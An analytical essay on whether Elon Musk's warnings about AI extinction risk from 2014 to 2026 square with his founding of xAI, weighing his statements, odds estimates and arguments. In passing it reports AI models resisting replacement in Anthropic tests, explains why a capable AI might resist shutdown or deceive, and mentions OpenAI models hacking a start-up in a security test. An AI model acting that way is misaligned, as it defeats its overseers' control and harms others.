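# Elon Musk's warnings about AI extinction risk and his decision to build xAI

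## Musk's place in AI and what consistency would mean

Elon Musk heads the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Since 2014 he has warned in public that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. In March 2023 he founded xAI, which competes to build the most capable AI models and sells them under the name Grok. Journalists noticed the tension on the day he announced the company, when *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’* (Pastis, 2023) covered the launch alongside nine years of his warnings. It is hard to say whether Musk has been inconsistent, partly because people use "inconsistent" for several different complaints, and partly because the evidence about what he believes varies widely in quality.

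### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership. The second part of the definition covers outcomes where people survive but cannot recover, such as a worldwide dictatorship that uses AI surveillance to make itself permanent. Many serious harms don't meet this definition. Pastis recounts that in 2017 Musk told American state governors that AI was a risk to the existence of civilization, also warned them about misinformation, and later wrote on Twitter that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. Only the first of these is plainly a claim about existential risk. A person could believe any one of them without the others, so anyone who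 accuses Musk of betraying his warnings has to specify which one.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and Musk's own definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, including at planning and scientific invention. Since September 2026, the word has also had a much looser use in the United States. President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Until the government settles on a legal definition, the new term covers the same technology as the old one (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*), so it includes ordinary chatbots.

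A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is far behind it now.

The basic worry is that training may give an AI model goals its developers did not intend. They do not write its goals line by line, but adjust it repeatedly toward behaviour that scores well. When a weak model turns out to have the wrong goal, they can notice the fault and retrain it. A system more capable than people would have a reason to prevent retraining or shutdown, even without malice, because either would keep it from reaching almost any goal, and it might be good enough at planning and deception to succeed. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician I. J. Good added in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design still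 better ones. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic, objects that such a machine will have no wish to preserve itself unless somebody builds one in. The usual reply is that a goal is enough if the machine can see that a shutdown would defeat it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in June 2025 that some existing models would disobey direct commands to avoid replacement in certain test scenarios.

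### Musk's roles in AI

Musk was involved with AI companies for about a decade before he founded xAI. He invested in DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory and later the maker of ChatGPT, and he left its board in 2018 after a dispute over who should control it. Tesla depends on AI for its driver-assistance software and for Optimus, a humanoid robot Musk unveiled in 2022.

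| Date | Company | Musk's role, or what changed |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2008 | Tesla | Chief executive |
| Before 2014 | DeepMind | Early investor |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Co-founder and board member |
| 2018 | OpenAI | Leaves the board |
| March 2023 | xAI | Founder; he announces the company on July 12 |
| March 2025 | xAI | Buys X Corp., Musk's social media company |
| February 2026 | xAI | SpaceX buys it |
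| July 2026 | xAI | Takes the name SpaceXAI |
| October 2026 | xAI | Takes the name SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence |

Musk founded xAI in the same month he signed the pause letter, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute that asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He started with eleven researchers. When SpaceX bought the company, Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's value at $250 billion and SpaceX's at $1 trillion. Musk was chief executive of both companies at the time of the sale, according to Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*.

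xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are the same business. In May 2026 Musk said that xAI would stop existing as a separate company, and it became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On October 4, days after Trump's order, an X user asked Musk whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, and he agreed. He gave no date, but the company was using the new name by October 12, when it published *Introducing The X Subscription* (SpaceXSI, 2026). The latest name reflects the government's vocabulary and is not evidence that the company has built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

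In judging Musk, the ownership of xAI matters more than the labels. SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A*, a version of the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale, that Musk would be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval, including the election of the board. He holds about 82% of the votes. He can overrule anyone at xAI, whereas at OpenAI he was one of several founders and could lose an argument. He may not make every engineering decision, but if xAI neglects something for years, he has had the power to fix it.

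### Four different charges

People who call Musk inconsistent may mean that his beliefs contradict each other, that he has changed his mind, that he acts against his beliefs, or that he does not believe what he says. Critics switch between these claims, often within a paragraph, but evidence for one may not support another.

Beliefs contradict each other when they cannot all be true. Someone who says that the corner shop never opens on Sundays, and that she will buy milk there this Sunday, has contradicted herself whatever her motives. Clear contradictions are rarer in the AI debate than they seem. A person can consistently believe that there is an 80% chance AI will make everyone rich and a 20% chance it will kill everyone. Believing that AI might kill everyone is also logically consistent with building it, because building AI is an act, and an act can be reckless given a belief but cannot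 contradict it. To show that Musk contradicted himself, a critic would need two incompatible claims he made about the same thing at about the same time, such as that nobody can make superintelligence safe and that xAI will.

When someone's conflicting claims come from different times, the more likely explanation is a change of mind. There is nothing wrong with that, and it would be odd if Musk had talked about AI since 2014 and learned nothing. It is still fair to ask when any change came, what prompted it and whether he has acknowledged it. A change that comes just as it becomes profitable looks suspicious, but in AI the profits and the new facts have tended to arrive together, so the suspicion is hard to confirm. Musk might also have changed his mind about two different things: how dangerous AI is, and whether his staying out of it would make anyone safer.

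Hypocrisy here means acting against a belief that one states and really holds. A doctor who tells patients to stop smoking and then goes outside for a cigarette is a hypocrite in this sense, but the advice is still correct. Likewise, proving that Musk is a hypocrite would not change how dangerous AI is.

This charge is difficult to judge because whether an act goes against a belief depends on what else the person believes. A woman may think that the run on her bank is a disaster for the town and still join the queue, because she expects the others to empty the bank with or without her. Musk makes a similar argument for entry, that others will build dangerous AI anyway, so a worried person does better to build it than to stand aside. If he believes that, then founding xAI was not in itself hypocritical. But someone who enters so that at least one developer will be careful has to be careful,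 and someone who enters because the leading companies are reckless has to be less reckless than they are. Musk can therefore build AI and be consistent if he had a reason for building it that makes sense for a man who fears extinction, and if he has since acted in line with that reason.

Insincerity is saying what one does not believe. A house buyer who thinks the roof is sound but tells the seller it is about to fail, in order to get a lower price, is dishonest even if the roof really is about to fail. The charge of insincerity against Musk is that he talks about extinction to slow his competitors down or to draw attention, and does not worry about it himself.

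A critic who thinks Musk never took the danger of AI seriously can't consistently accuse him of acting against his fear of it. The distinction between insincerity and hypocrisy is less clear in practice, because belief comes in degrees. Someone might think a catastrophe has a one in twenty chance of happening but talk as though the chance were one in two. People also talk themselves into convenient opinions and then sincerely believe them.

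### What each kind of evidence can show

No one can inspect Musk's beliefs directly, so they have to be inferred from what he has said, written, paid for, sworn to and done. These things are not equally good evidence. The most useful distinction is whether an act required him to give up money, freedom or advantage. Such acts are stronger evidence of belief than words that required no sacrifice, because a person who did not hold the belief would have had less reason to act that way.

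Speeches, interviews and posts are cheap in this sense. They are good evidence of what Musk wanted an audience to hear and on what date, which is nearly all one needs in order to look for contradictions or to trace a change of mind. On sincerity they are weak. They gain some weight when the speaker had little to win by them: whatever Musk was doing when he warned about AI in 2014, he was not trying to hold back the rivals of a company that he would found nine years later. (He did already run Tesla, so he was never a man without commercial interests.)

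A grant is better evidence of worry because the donor does not get the money back. How much better depends on the donor's wealth, since a sum that would ruin a schoolteacher may matter little to a billionaire, and on what the donor received in return. Donors get gratitude, access and sometimes a say in what researchers work on. An investment, unlike a grant, can also make money. Musk's shares in DeepMind could rise in value, so we cannot tell from the payment alone whether he was worried, hopeful about the returns, or both.

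Musk's private emails have the advantage that he was not performing for the public, but he often wanted something from the people he was writing to. A founder who tells his partners that the fate of humanity depends on their arrangement may mean it, and may also be bargaining for control. Musk's correspondence with the other founders of OpenAI also became public largely through his lawsuit against the company, in which each side had strong reason to release the messages that helped it. An email can be convincing evidence that he held a worry at a certain date, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that he didn't.

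Sworn testimony carries a penalty for lying, and an opposing lawyer can test it, but it is also very carefully prepared by someone with a great deal to gain from being believed. The parts that hurt the witness deserve the most trust. In April 2026, at the trial of that lawsuit, Musk conceded that xAI had partly relied on distillation, which meant training Grok on the output of OpenAI's models. He had no obvious reason to make that up. The oath adds much less credibility when a witness describes his own admirable motives from years earlier, because hardly anybody could prove him wrong.

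A company's conduct is harder to fake than any of these. Hiring, spending, testing and release dates show what its leaders put first when they had to choose, but not why. When xAI launched, according to Pastis, its website named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, and Musk had recruited several members of the team from rivals, including DeepMind and Microsoft. This can be read as a frightened man gathering the best people to do the job carefully, or as a competitor hiring talent and adding a respectable name. Later behaviour can make one reading more likely, but even a poor safety record could come from either a man who does not care about the danger or one who cares but has convinced himself that falling behind would be worse.

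For this reason, agreement between different kinds of evidence is stronger support than a large amount of one kind. Ten speeches share the same weakness, so the tenth adds little. A speech, a private email from the same year and a payment that brought Musk no obvious benefit have different weaknesses. If all three point to the same fear, it is much less likely that he was pretending that year. He may still have felt differently later, when he had his own AI company to run.

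## Public warnings from 2014 to 2018

### Where the worry came from

Musk feared AI before he warned about it publicly. In 2012 he met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, at a conference, and Hassabis then visited him at the SpaceX rocket factory. Isaacson (2023) reports in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk explained in the canteen that he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness could survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. Musk was silent for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right. He bought a stake in DeepMind to keep watch on it.

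Other accounts disagree about who raised the danger. Maureen Dowd told the story in Vanity Fair in 2017, in a passage reprinted by Taylor, a magazine executive. In her version, Hassabis said he was working on the most important project in the world, superintelligence. Musk answered that this was one reason to colonize Mars, because people would need a refuge if AI turned on them. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. In the New York Times version, which Gizmodo summarized, Musk had never considered that AI might follow people to Mars, and Hassabis, who wanted him to invest, left him speechless. All three writers published years afterwards, so the details are shaky. Musk dated a milder unease to his student days. In Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk’s Vision for the Future* (2015), the transcript of a talk he gave that October, he recalled that in college he had picked out five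 things that would most affect humanity. Genetics and AI were the two he thought might either help or harm.

In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that AI could have "scary outcomes" and mentioned *The Terminator*, according to Fortune (2017). The investor Roger McNamee responded that worrying about AI was irrelevant when there were government surveillance and unwinnable wars to think about, and that people would quite likely have polluted the earth beyond repair before any of it worked (The Christian Science Monitor, *Will the machines take over?*). On August 2 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014).

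Musk gave no reasons in the post, but Bostrom gives them at length in the book. He argues that nearly any goal, however pointless, would give a very intelligent machine a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. He also argues that the first group to build a superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could ever challenge it. Much of what Musk later said about anthills and dictators follows this reasoning closely. By that autumn, Musk had also sat for some months on the advisory board of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

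### The question at MIT

Musk gave his most famous warning on October 24, 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. After he had talked for more than an hour, mainly about rockets and space, an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it in general, and whether it was anywhere near ready. The Daily Dot printed the exchange in *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*.

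Musk said that people should be very careful with AI, that it was "probably" humanity's biggest existential threat, if he had to guess, and that he was coming to favor some kind of regulation. He did not say whether he planned to enter the field. He said that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and compared it to the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water feels sure he can control the demon, and can't. Someone then asked him whether this ruled out sending to Mars HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk answered that the AI he had in mind would make HAL look like a puppy dog.

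Some reporters dropped Musk's hedges. Vice's *Elon Musk* reported that he called AI the "biggest existential threat there is", but in the transcript he was guessing and said "probably". Live Science reported that he was so caught up in thinking about AI that he had to ask the next person to repeat her question, a small detail that looks more like preoccupation than performance.

Musk's demon remark is a weak argument. He claimed that people who summon something powerful overestimate their ability to control it, but he gave no reason to think that AI resembles a demon. Demons also want to do harm, and he later insisted that AI need not. His comparison with HAL makes a more definite point. An astronaut manages to switch HAL off in the film, but if a real superintelligence were as far beyond HAL as Musk suggested, nobody should count on doing the same.

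### Faster than people expect

Musk gave the missing reasons gradually over the next four years. At Stanford in 2015, he argued that AI progress was accelerating and that people would fail to notice because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He proposed measuring the acceleration through predictions. If the date by which you expect a given ability moves earlier each year, the field is accelerating. He said self-driving met this test because, over three years, his own estimate had fallen from ten years away to three or less.

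The test is ingenious but not very reliable, because it measures the forecaster's mood as well as the technology. Someone who grows more excited about driverless cars every year will conclude that progress on them is accelerating, whatever the engineers have achieved.

Musk had better evidence for his warnings by March 2018, when he spoke at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. Google's AlphaGo had beaten the world's best players of Go, a board game that computers had long failed to master. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself and passed human level in about 70 hours, according to *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018). It then beat AlphaGo by 100 games to nil, Inverse reported. Musk said he was close to the cutting edge of AI and that it "scares the hell out of me". MedCity News' *Elon Musk* quotes him calling the experts who were not worried "fools".

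Musk argued that because AI improves exponentially and people expect the near future to resemble the recent past, dangerous systems will arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Go is a favourable example of rapid improvement because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise millions of times at no risk and always learn whether it won. Running a company or a laboratory doesn't offer such clear rules or feedback. Still, Musk pointed to a real pattern, and later developments have supported his general claim better than his example of self-driving cars.

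### Harm without malice

Musk explained why AI might be dangerous in Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, in a clip that Fortune (2016) published. He said the biggest risk was that AI would follow the will of the people who set its "utility function" (the score it tries to maximize), not that it would develop a will of its own. In his example, a hedge fund tells its AI only to maximize the value of the portfolio, and the AI shorts consumer stocks, buys defence stocks and starts a war.

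Two years later, in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, he used a homelier example. Road builders do not hate ants, he said in Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, but if an anthill is in the way of the road, it goes. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is roughly this:

1. A capable AI pursues the goal it has, by whatever means work best.
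2. People specify goals badly and leave out most of what they care about.
3. Some of the best means to a badly specified goal harm people.
4. People cannot stop a system that is far more capable than they are.
5. So a superintelligence could destroy humanity without any ill will.

An AI clever enough to arrange a war would probably know that the fund manager did not want one. But it could know this without having the manager's wishes as a goal, and in Musk's story its only goal is the portfolio. The fourth step is harder to defend, and the two examples differ on this step. In the road example, the machine is already as far above people as people are above ants. The hedge fund's AI only has to be cunning and unsupervised, which is easier to imagine and also easier to prevent.

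Musk used the same reasoning to explain why he could fear AI and still sell cars that use it. In February 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker said that if Musk were serious he would stop building self-driving cars. In a post reproduced by Fortune (2018), Musk answered that Pinker had confused narrow AI, such as the software in a car, with general AI, which has vastly more computing power and an "open-ended utility function". Two weeks later, at South by Southwest, he said that narrow AI would bring lost jobs and better weapons but was not a risk to the species, as Syrmopoulos reported in *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*. This distinction is a fair defense of Tesla's cars, but it doesn't defend xAI, which set out to build general AI.

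### The immortal dictator

From early on, Musk also feared what people would do with AI that worked. According to Isaacson's biography, as recounted in Fortune (2023), he told Hassabis at the end of 2013, when Google was about to buy DeepMind, that Google's Larry Page should not control the future of AI. He made the fear public on June 1, 2016, at the Code Conference, a technology event. *Elon Musk Fears A.I* (Leaf, 2017) quotes him as saying that people might find themselves under a despot, which could be the computer "or the people controlling the computer". When his interviewers pressed him to say which company worried him, he said there was only one but would not name it.

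Musk gave the fullest version of this warning in Paine's film. He said that one company or a small group might develop superintelligence before everyone else and use it to take over the world. Human dictators eventually die, but an AI would not, so the world would have "an immortal dictator" it could never escape. This would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if nobody were killed. The point about death is weaker than it sounds, since parties and dynasties outlive their founders. A better reason to expect the dictatorship to last is that a superintelligent ruler could notice and defeat every attempt at rebellion.

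Musk was unclear about who the dictator would be. Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, understood him to mean the developer. In the longer quotation that Live Science printed, Musk begins with a company that takes over the world and ends with an AI that rules it. Someone who trusts himself could hope to keep an obedient AI out of a tyrant's hands by becoming its owner, but ownership would not help against an AI that no one, including its owner, could control.

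### Spreading AI and restraining it

For the danger of concentration Musk had a remedy, which was to give AI to everybody. He told the Code Conference that if each person had an AI agent, the collective will of the others could overcome a bad actor, according to Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*. He presented OpenAI, then about six months old and non-profit, as a way of getting there. (The organizers published only a video, so the wording varies a little from one report to another.)

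He explained his view more carefully that September to Sam Altman, another founder of OpenAI and later its chief executive, in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). He stressed that he was making a prediction, not advocating anything, and that wide access was the best of the alternatives he could think of. He argued that if one company or a few people control a very powerful AI, they may misuse it, and even if they don't intend to, a dictator or a foreign intelligence service may steal it from them. He considered both situations unstable, so he thought nobody should have sole control and AI should be widely available. Musk was acting on this view himself, and told Altman that he spent half a day at OpenAI most weeks while running two companies.

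Musk's point about theft was that concentrated AI is dangerous even when its owner is trustworthy, and he made no exception for himself.

The plan depends on two assumptions that Musk did not defend. One is that a well-meaning majority can protect itself with AIs about as good as the attacker's. That may be true of fraud or propaganda, where defenders can often repair the damage, but it is doubtful for a threat like an engineered virus, which one person might release faster than millions of others could produce a vaccine. The other is that each AI does what its user wants, and Musk's own hedge fund story is a reason to doubt it. A billion AIs with badly chosen goals would not be safer than one. Musk played down this danger to Altman, saying he didn't think the risk was of AI developing a will of its own right away.

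Musk's comparisons of AI with weapons suggest restricting access to it, not giving it to everyone. In 2014 he called AI "potentially" more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2017 he told state governors that it was the greatest risk civilization faced, and wrote that unregulated AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". In March 2018 he said that the danger of AI exceeded that of nuclear warheads "by a lot", and that since governments oversee who makes warheads, they should oversee AI too. Nobody proposes to make the world safe from nuclear weapons by giving them to everyone. Yet in Paine's film, released a few weeks later, Musk still called democratized AI the "least scary future" he could think of, as SmartCompany quoted him.

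Musk could partly reconcile the two claims. Governments let almost anyone own a car but still set crash standards, and a public body could similarly check the safety of many competing developers. This works if wide access means access to tested products, but not if anyone may have the most powerful systems and use them as they like. The talk of everyone's agents jointly overpowering a bad actor's suggests something close to that unrestricted access. Musk never said where he would set the limit. A change of mind does not easily explain the conflict either, since he was making both claims in the same spring, although he may have recorded the film interview some time earlier.

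In September 2017, Musk posted a warning that linked a third world war to national competition over AI. Analytics India Magazine quotes him naming China, Russia and soon every country strong in computer science. This danger doesn't require superintelligence, only governments that fear falling behind. It complicates the case for spreading AI, because doing so creates more such competitors. Musk might have answered that countries would stop racing once none could hope to lead alone, but he doesn't seem to have said so.

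### Merging with the machines

Musk's second remedy was to merge humans with AI. At the Code Conference he said that people risked becoming like house cats to a far cleverer AI, and The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us* pointed out that this was his idea of a benign outcome. He said that a "neural lace" in the brain might prevent it, that somebody had to build one, and that if nobody else did, he probably should (BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots*). The same year he founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants. In April 2017 he said its aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other".

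Musk explained his reasoning to Altman, and at greater length to the podcaster Joe Rogan in a September 2018 interview that The Singju Post transcribed. He argued that people are already cyborgs of a sort, because their phones and computers remember and calculate for them, but that the connection is slow, especially when they have to type with two thumbs. With a fast enough link, AI could become a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which Musk treats as the seat of the primal drives, and the cortex, which does the thinking. If anyone who wanted this could have it, the future would reflect the combined wishes of billions of people. There would be no separate AI to control because, as he told Altman, "we are the AI, collectively".

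A fast connection between a brain and a superintelligence does not determine which is in charge, and might equally well let the superintelligence steer the brain. Musk told Rogan that the clever cortex spends most of its effort keeping the primitive limbic system happy. His plan needed the AI layer to serve the person in the same way, but he gave no reason why it would. Bostrom had already doubted in *Superintelligence* that implants would help much, arguing that the brain is limited less by how fast it receives information than by how fast it makes sense of it. If AI improves exponentially, as Musk believed, superintelligence would also probably arrive before billions of people could have brain surgery.

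This is also the only argument here tied to a product. Whenever Musk warned after 2017 that people must merge with AI or fall behind it, he was describing the market for Neuralink, a company he owned.

### Resignation in 2018

Musk told Rogan that he worried less about AI than before, mostly because he had become more fatalistic. He had warned President Obama, members of Congress and the state governors. He described his years of trying to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it as "futile". He now expected AI to end up outside human control, which might turn out terrible or great. He thought the main danger before then was that people would use it as a weapon against each other.

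Musk told Altman in 2016 that fatalism made him less afraid because it meant accepting the probabilities. He cited SpaceX, which he had started even though he thought it had less than a 10% chance of success. A fatalist can feel calmer even if the odds have not changed, so Musk's fatalism about AI should not be read as a lower estimate of the danger.

By then Musk had dropped or weakened several arguments, including the case for slowing AI, at least for the time being, and the idea of Mars as a refuge from AI, to which Hassabis had given a good answer. At South by Southwest he still wanted a base on Mars, but according to the highlights in Daily Kos' *Elon Musk at SWSX On Mars Rockets AI Energy*, he wanted it to preserve some of civilization in case of a third world war. In the Rogan interview he argued for wide distribution of AI mainly through implants for anyone who wanted them, though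 one long conversation is slight evidence that he had given up on other forms of distribution.

Musk's remaining views were hard to reconcile. He told Rogan that one thing was certain, "we will not control it", but also that after a successful merger the outcome would be the sum of human will. He did not say that people would lose control only if they failed to merge, though he may have meant that. The fatalism also made it easier for him to build AI himself. Someone who thinks nobody can stop AI has much less to lose by joining in than someone who thinks restraint could still work and that holding back would set an example. In 2018 Musk applied this reasoning ("if you can't beat it, join it") to brain implants, not to founding an AI company.

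Later that year, in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk complained that people were like children in a playground, worrying more about who had called whom a name than about whether AI would destroy humanity. He called this "insane."

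## Public statements on extinction risk since ChatGPT

In 2018 Musk sounded resigned. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 he raised the alarm again by signing the pause letter. That November he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would "most likely" have a positive effect and make goods and services abundant, Fortune (2023) reported. He also compared AI to a genie that grants wishes, and said those stories usually don't end well. He had made the same point in 2016 with his hedge fund story. Musk has continued to express both hope and fear since then, but he has changed how he talks about them.

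### The odds he has given

Musk gave Sunak no figure for the danger. In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit in Silicon Valley, he put it at 10% to 20% and said that the positive scenario outweighed the negative one, according to Upstox's *Can AI end humanity?* That October he repeated the range at an investment conference in Riyadh and called AI "a significant existential threat", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*.

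Musk gave three more estimates in 2025. Sportskeeda quoted the one he gave Joe Rogan in February, and The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us* quoted the one he gave Senator Ted Cruz soon afterwards. Gigafact's *I think it's 80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome* transcribed a clip of the third, from an event called X Takeover.

Musk gave no numerical estimate of the risk in his main interviews of 2026. In July he told The Economist that it was "not zero". In October he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that AI might be an existential threat, according to Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026). In December he said on a podcast from Tablet, an American magazine, that superintelligence might kill all or nearly all people and that the chance of this was not zero. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the remark in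 *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026).

| Date | Occasion | What Musk said about the odds | What he was estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Conversation with Rishi Sunak | "most likely a positive effect"; no figure | AI's overall effect |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | "about 10% or 20% or something like that" | AI ends humanity |
| October 2024 | Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh | "10% to 20%"; "most likely going to be great" | AI "goes bad", which he did not define |
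| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 80% for a good outcome; "only 20%" for a bad one | Annihilation |
| Early 2025 | Interview with Ted Cruz | "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" | Killer robots annihilate humanity within five to ten years |
| July 2025 | Launch of Grok 4 | Most likely good; no figure | AI's effect on humanity |
| Summer 2025 | X Takeover | 80%, maybe 90%, "awesome"; 10% not | A situation "like Terminator" |
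| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | "It's not zero" | Risk from AI and robots |
| October 2026 | Isaacson's podcast, *The Builders* | The threat remains; no figure | Existential threat |
| December 2026 | Tablet's podcast | Not zero | Superintelligence kills all or nearly all people |

Between March 2024 and the summer of 2025, every figure Musk gave for the chance of a bad outcome was between 10% and 20%. The differences within that range mean little, because he gave Cruz both ends of it in one answer. His later "not zero" is not clearly a lower estimate, because in Riyadh he said "10% to 20%" and "the chances aren't zero" in consecutive sentences about the same danger. He may have grown more hopeful since 2025, but he has not said by how much.

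In the part of the Economist transcript published on the web page *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk neither confirmed nor withdrew the estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction. When the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, brought up the figure, he replied that the risk was not zero. When she asked again whether he still believed it, he said that in the long run we are all dead, and went on to talk about the heat death of the universe. The page's summary nonetheless states that he "maintained" the figure in July 2026.

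It is much less clear what the number measures. "Goes bad" covers annihilation and much else, so it should be more likely than annihilation alone, yet Musk gives both the same odds. He told Rogan that the future would be either "super awesome or super bad", and his example of a bad outcome was an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone. A permanent tyranny of that kind would be an existential catastrophe, but not annihilation. So the 10–20% is probably best read as a rough guess at the chance of any existential catastrophe, whichever term Musk used.

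Of these estimates, only Musk's answer to Cruz includes a time frame. A 20% risk spread evenly over ten years is a little more than 2% a year.

### From alarm to acceptance

On July 9, 2025, Musk presented Grok 4, which he called the smartest AI in the world. He said the speed of progress was "in some ways a little terrifying" and asked whether it would be good or bad for humanity. He thought it would most likely be good, but he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because even then "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

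Musk was consoling himself, much as he had in 2016 and 2018, when he described fatalism as a relief. He was not saying that he would welcome a catastrophe. People may resign themselves to a danger they can't do anything about, but it was strange for Musk to do so while showing off a product that he controlled and believed to be the most capable of its kind.

Musk went further in the interview with The Economist a year later. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and he thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten, since nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of people. Minton Beddoes said he used to sound worried about killer robots but now seemed relaxed, and asked whether he had changed his view. He said there was still a risk, but that he had come to a "philosophical conclusion to look on the bright side". When she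 suggested that he was hoping for the best and going along for the ride, he agreed, saying, "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point."

In that answer, Musk described choosing to focus on the bright side of his own forecast, and he cited no discovery that had made AI safer. The choice was apparently not very firm, since he also said that AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* called the bright side a convenient choice for a man with his interests.

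He gave two reasons for it. He could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and he said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. The first reason repeats his fatalism of 2018, which is compatible with wishing there were a way to stop AI. The second is new, and it is his clearest departure from the position he took when he signed the pause letter. It doesn't quite contradict the letter, because a six-month halt is not a permanent stop, and he introduced the thought with "at times I think". Two months later he supported a call to slow AI down.

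Musk also told Minton Beddoes that his attempt to make AI safer had backfired. He said that for a long time he had declined to take part in AI, or had created OpenAI only as a counterweight to Google. Then some of OpenAI's people left to found Anthropic, which he now considered the leader, and all this sped AI up, which he had not intended. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration" and that one could either be sad about it or "join the club". The admission is unusually frank, but it supports at least as well the conclusion that if founding OpenAI in 2015 sped up the race, founding xAI in 2023 probably did too.

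Musk gave the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had hacked a start-up during a security test. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) argued that the news undermined his dismissal of safety concerns. This is a little unfair, since he could hardly have known about the hack and, in the same interview, proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security (Fortune, 2026). He had accepted that AI was coming but still saw a need for checks on it.

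In October, Isaacson asked Musk about his apparent swings, from calling for a worldwide pause to building models himself. In 虎嗅网's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk answers that he had never denied the threat, but that no individual could halt a global race, so he could either watch or take part. Lenta.ru put the threat in its headline, though an editor could as easily have chosen Musk's resignation to the race. Some of the apparent swing in his mood since 2023 comes from which half of an answer the press chose to print.

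### The biological bootloader

On August 3, 2014, the day after he compared AI to nuclear weapons, Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that this looked increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces the phrase from the 2014 post to one of April 2, 2025, in which Musk said that humanity increasingly appeared to be such a bootloader.

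In October 2026, Musk gave a more positive meaning to the image of humanity as a biological bootloader for machine intelligence. He said that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he continued to warn about AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). He had made the same prediction in 2014, when he hoped it was false.

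Musk has often assumed that humans would survive a handover to AI. In posts that Gizmodo described, he said that an AI thinking far enough ahead would "care about increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars". But the AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, interpreted a February 2026 interview as a sign that Musk had become less concerned about whether humans survive at all.

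Tablet's interviewer asked him in December whether being a bootloader was a tragedy or just the way of nature. A second Chinese translation with the same main title, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), gives his answer. He expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but did not think humans should therefore disappear. He argued that humanity should remain as a safety net, because people have shown that they can survive on Earth and nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. His ideal was the Culture, the society in Iain Banks's science fiction novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish.

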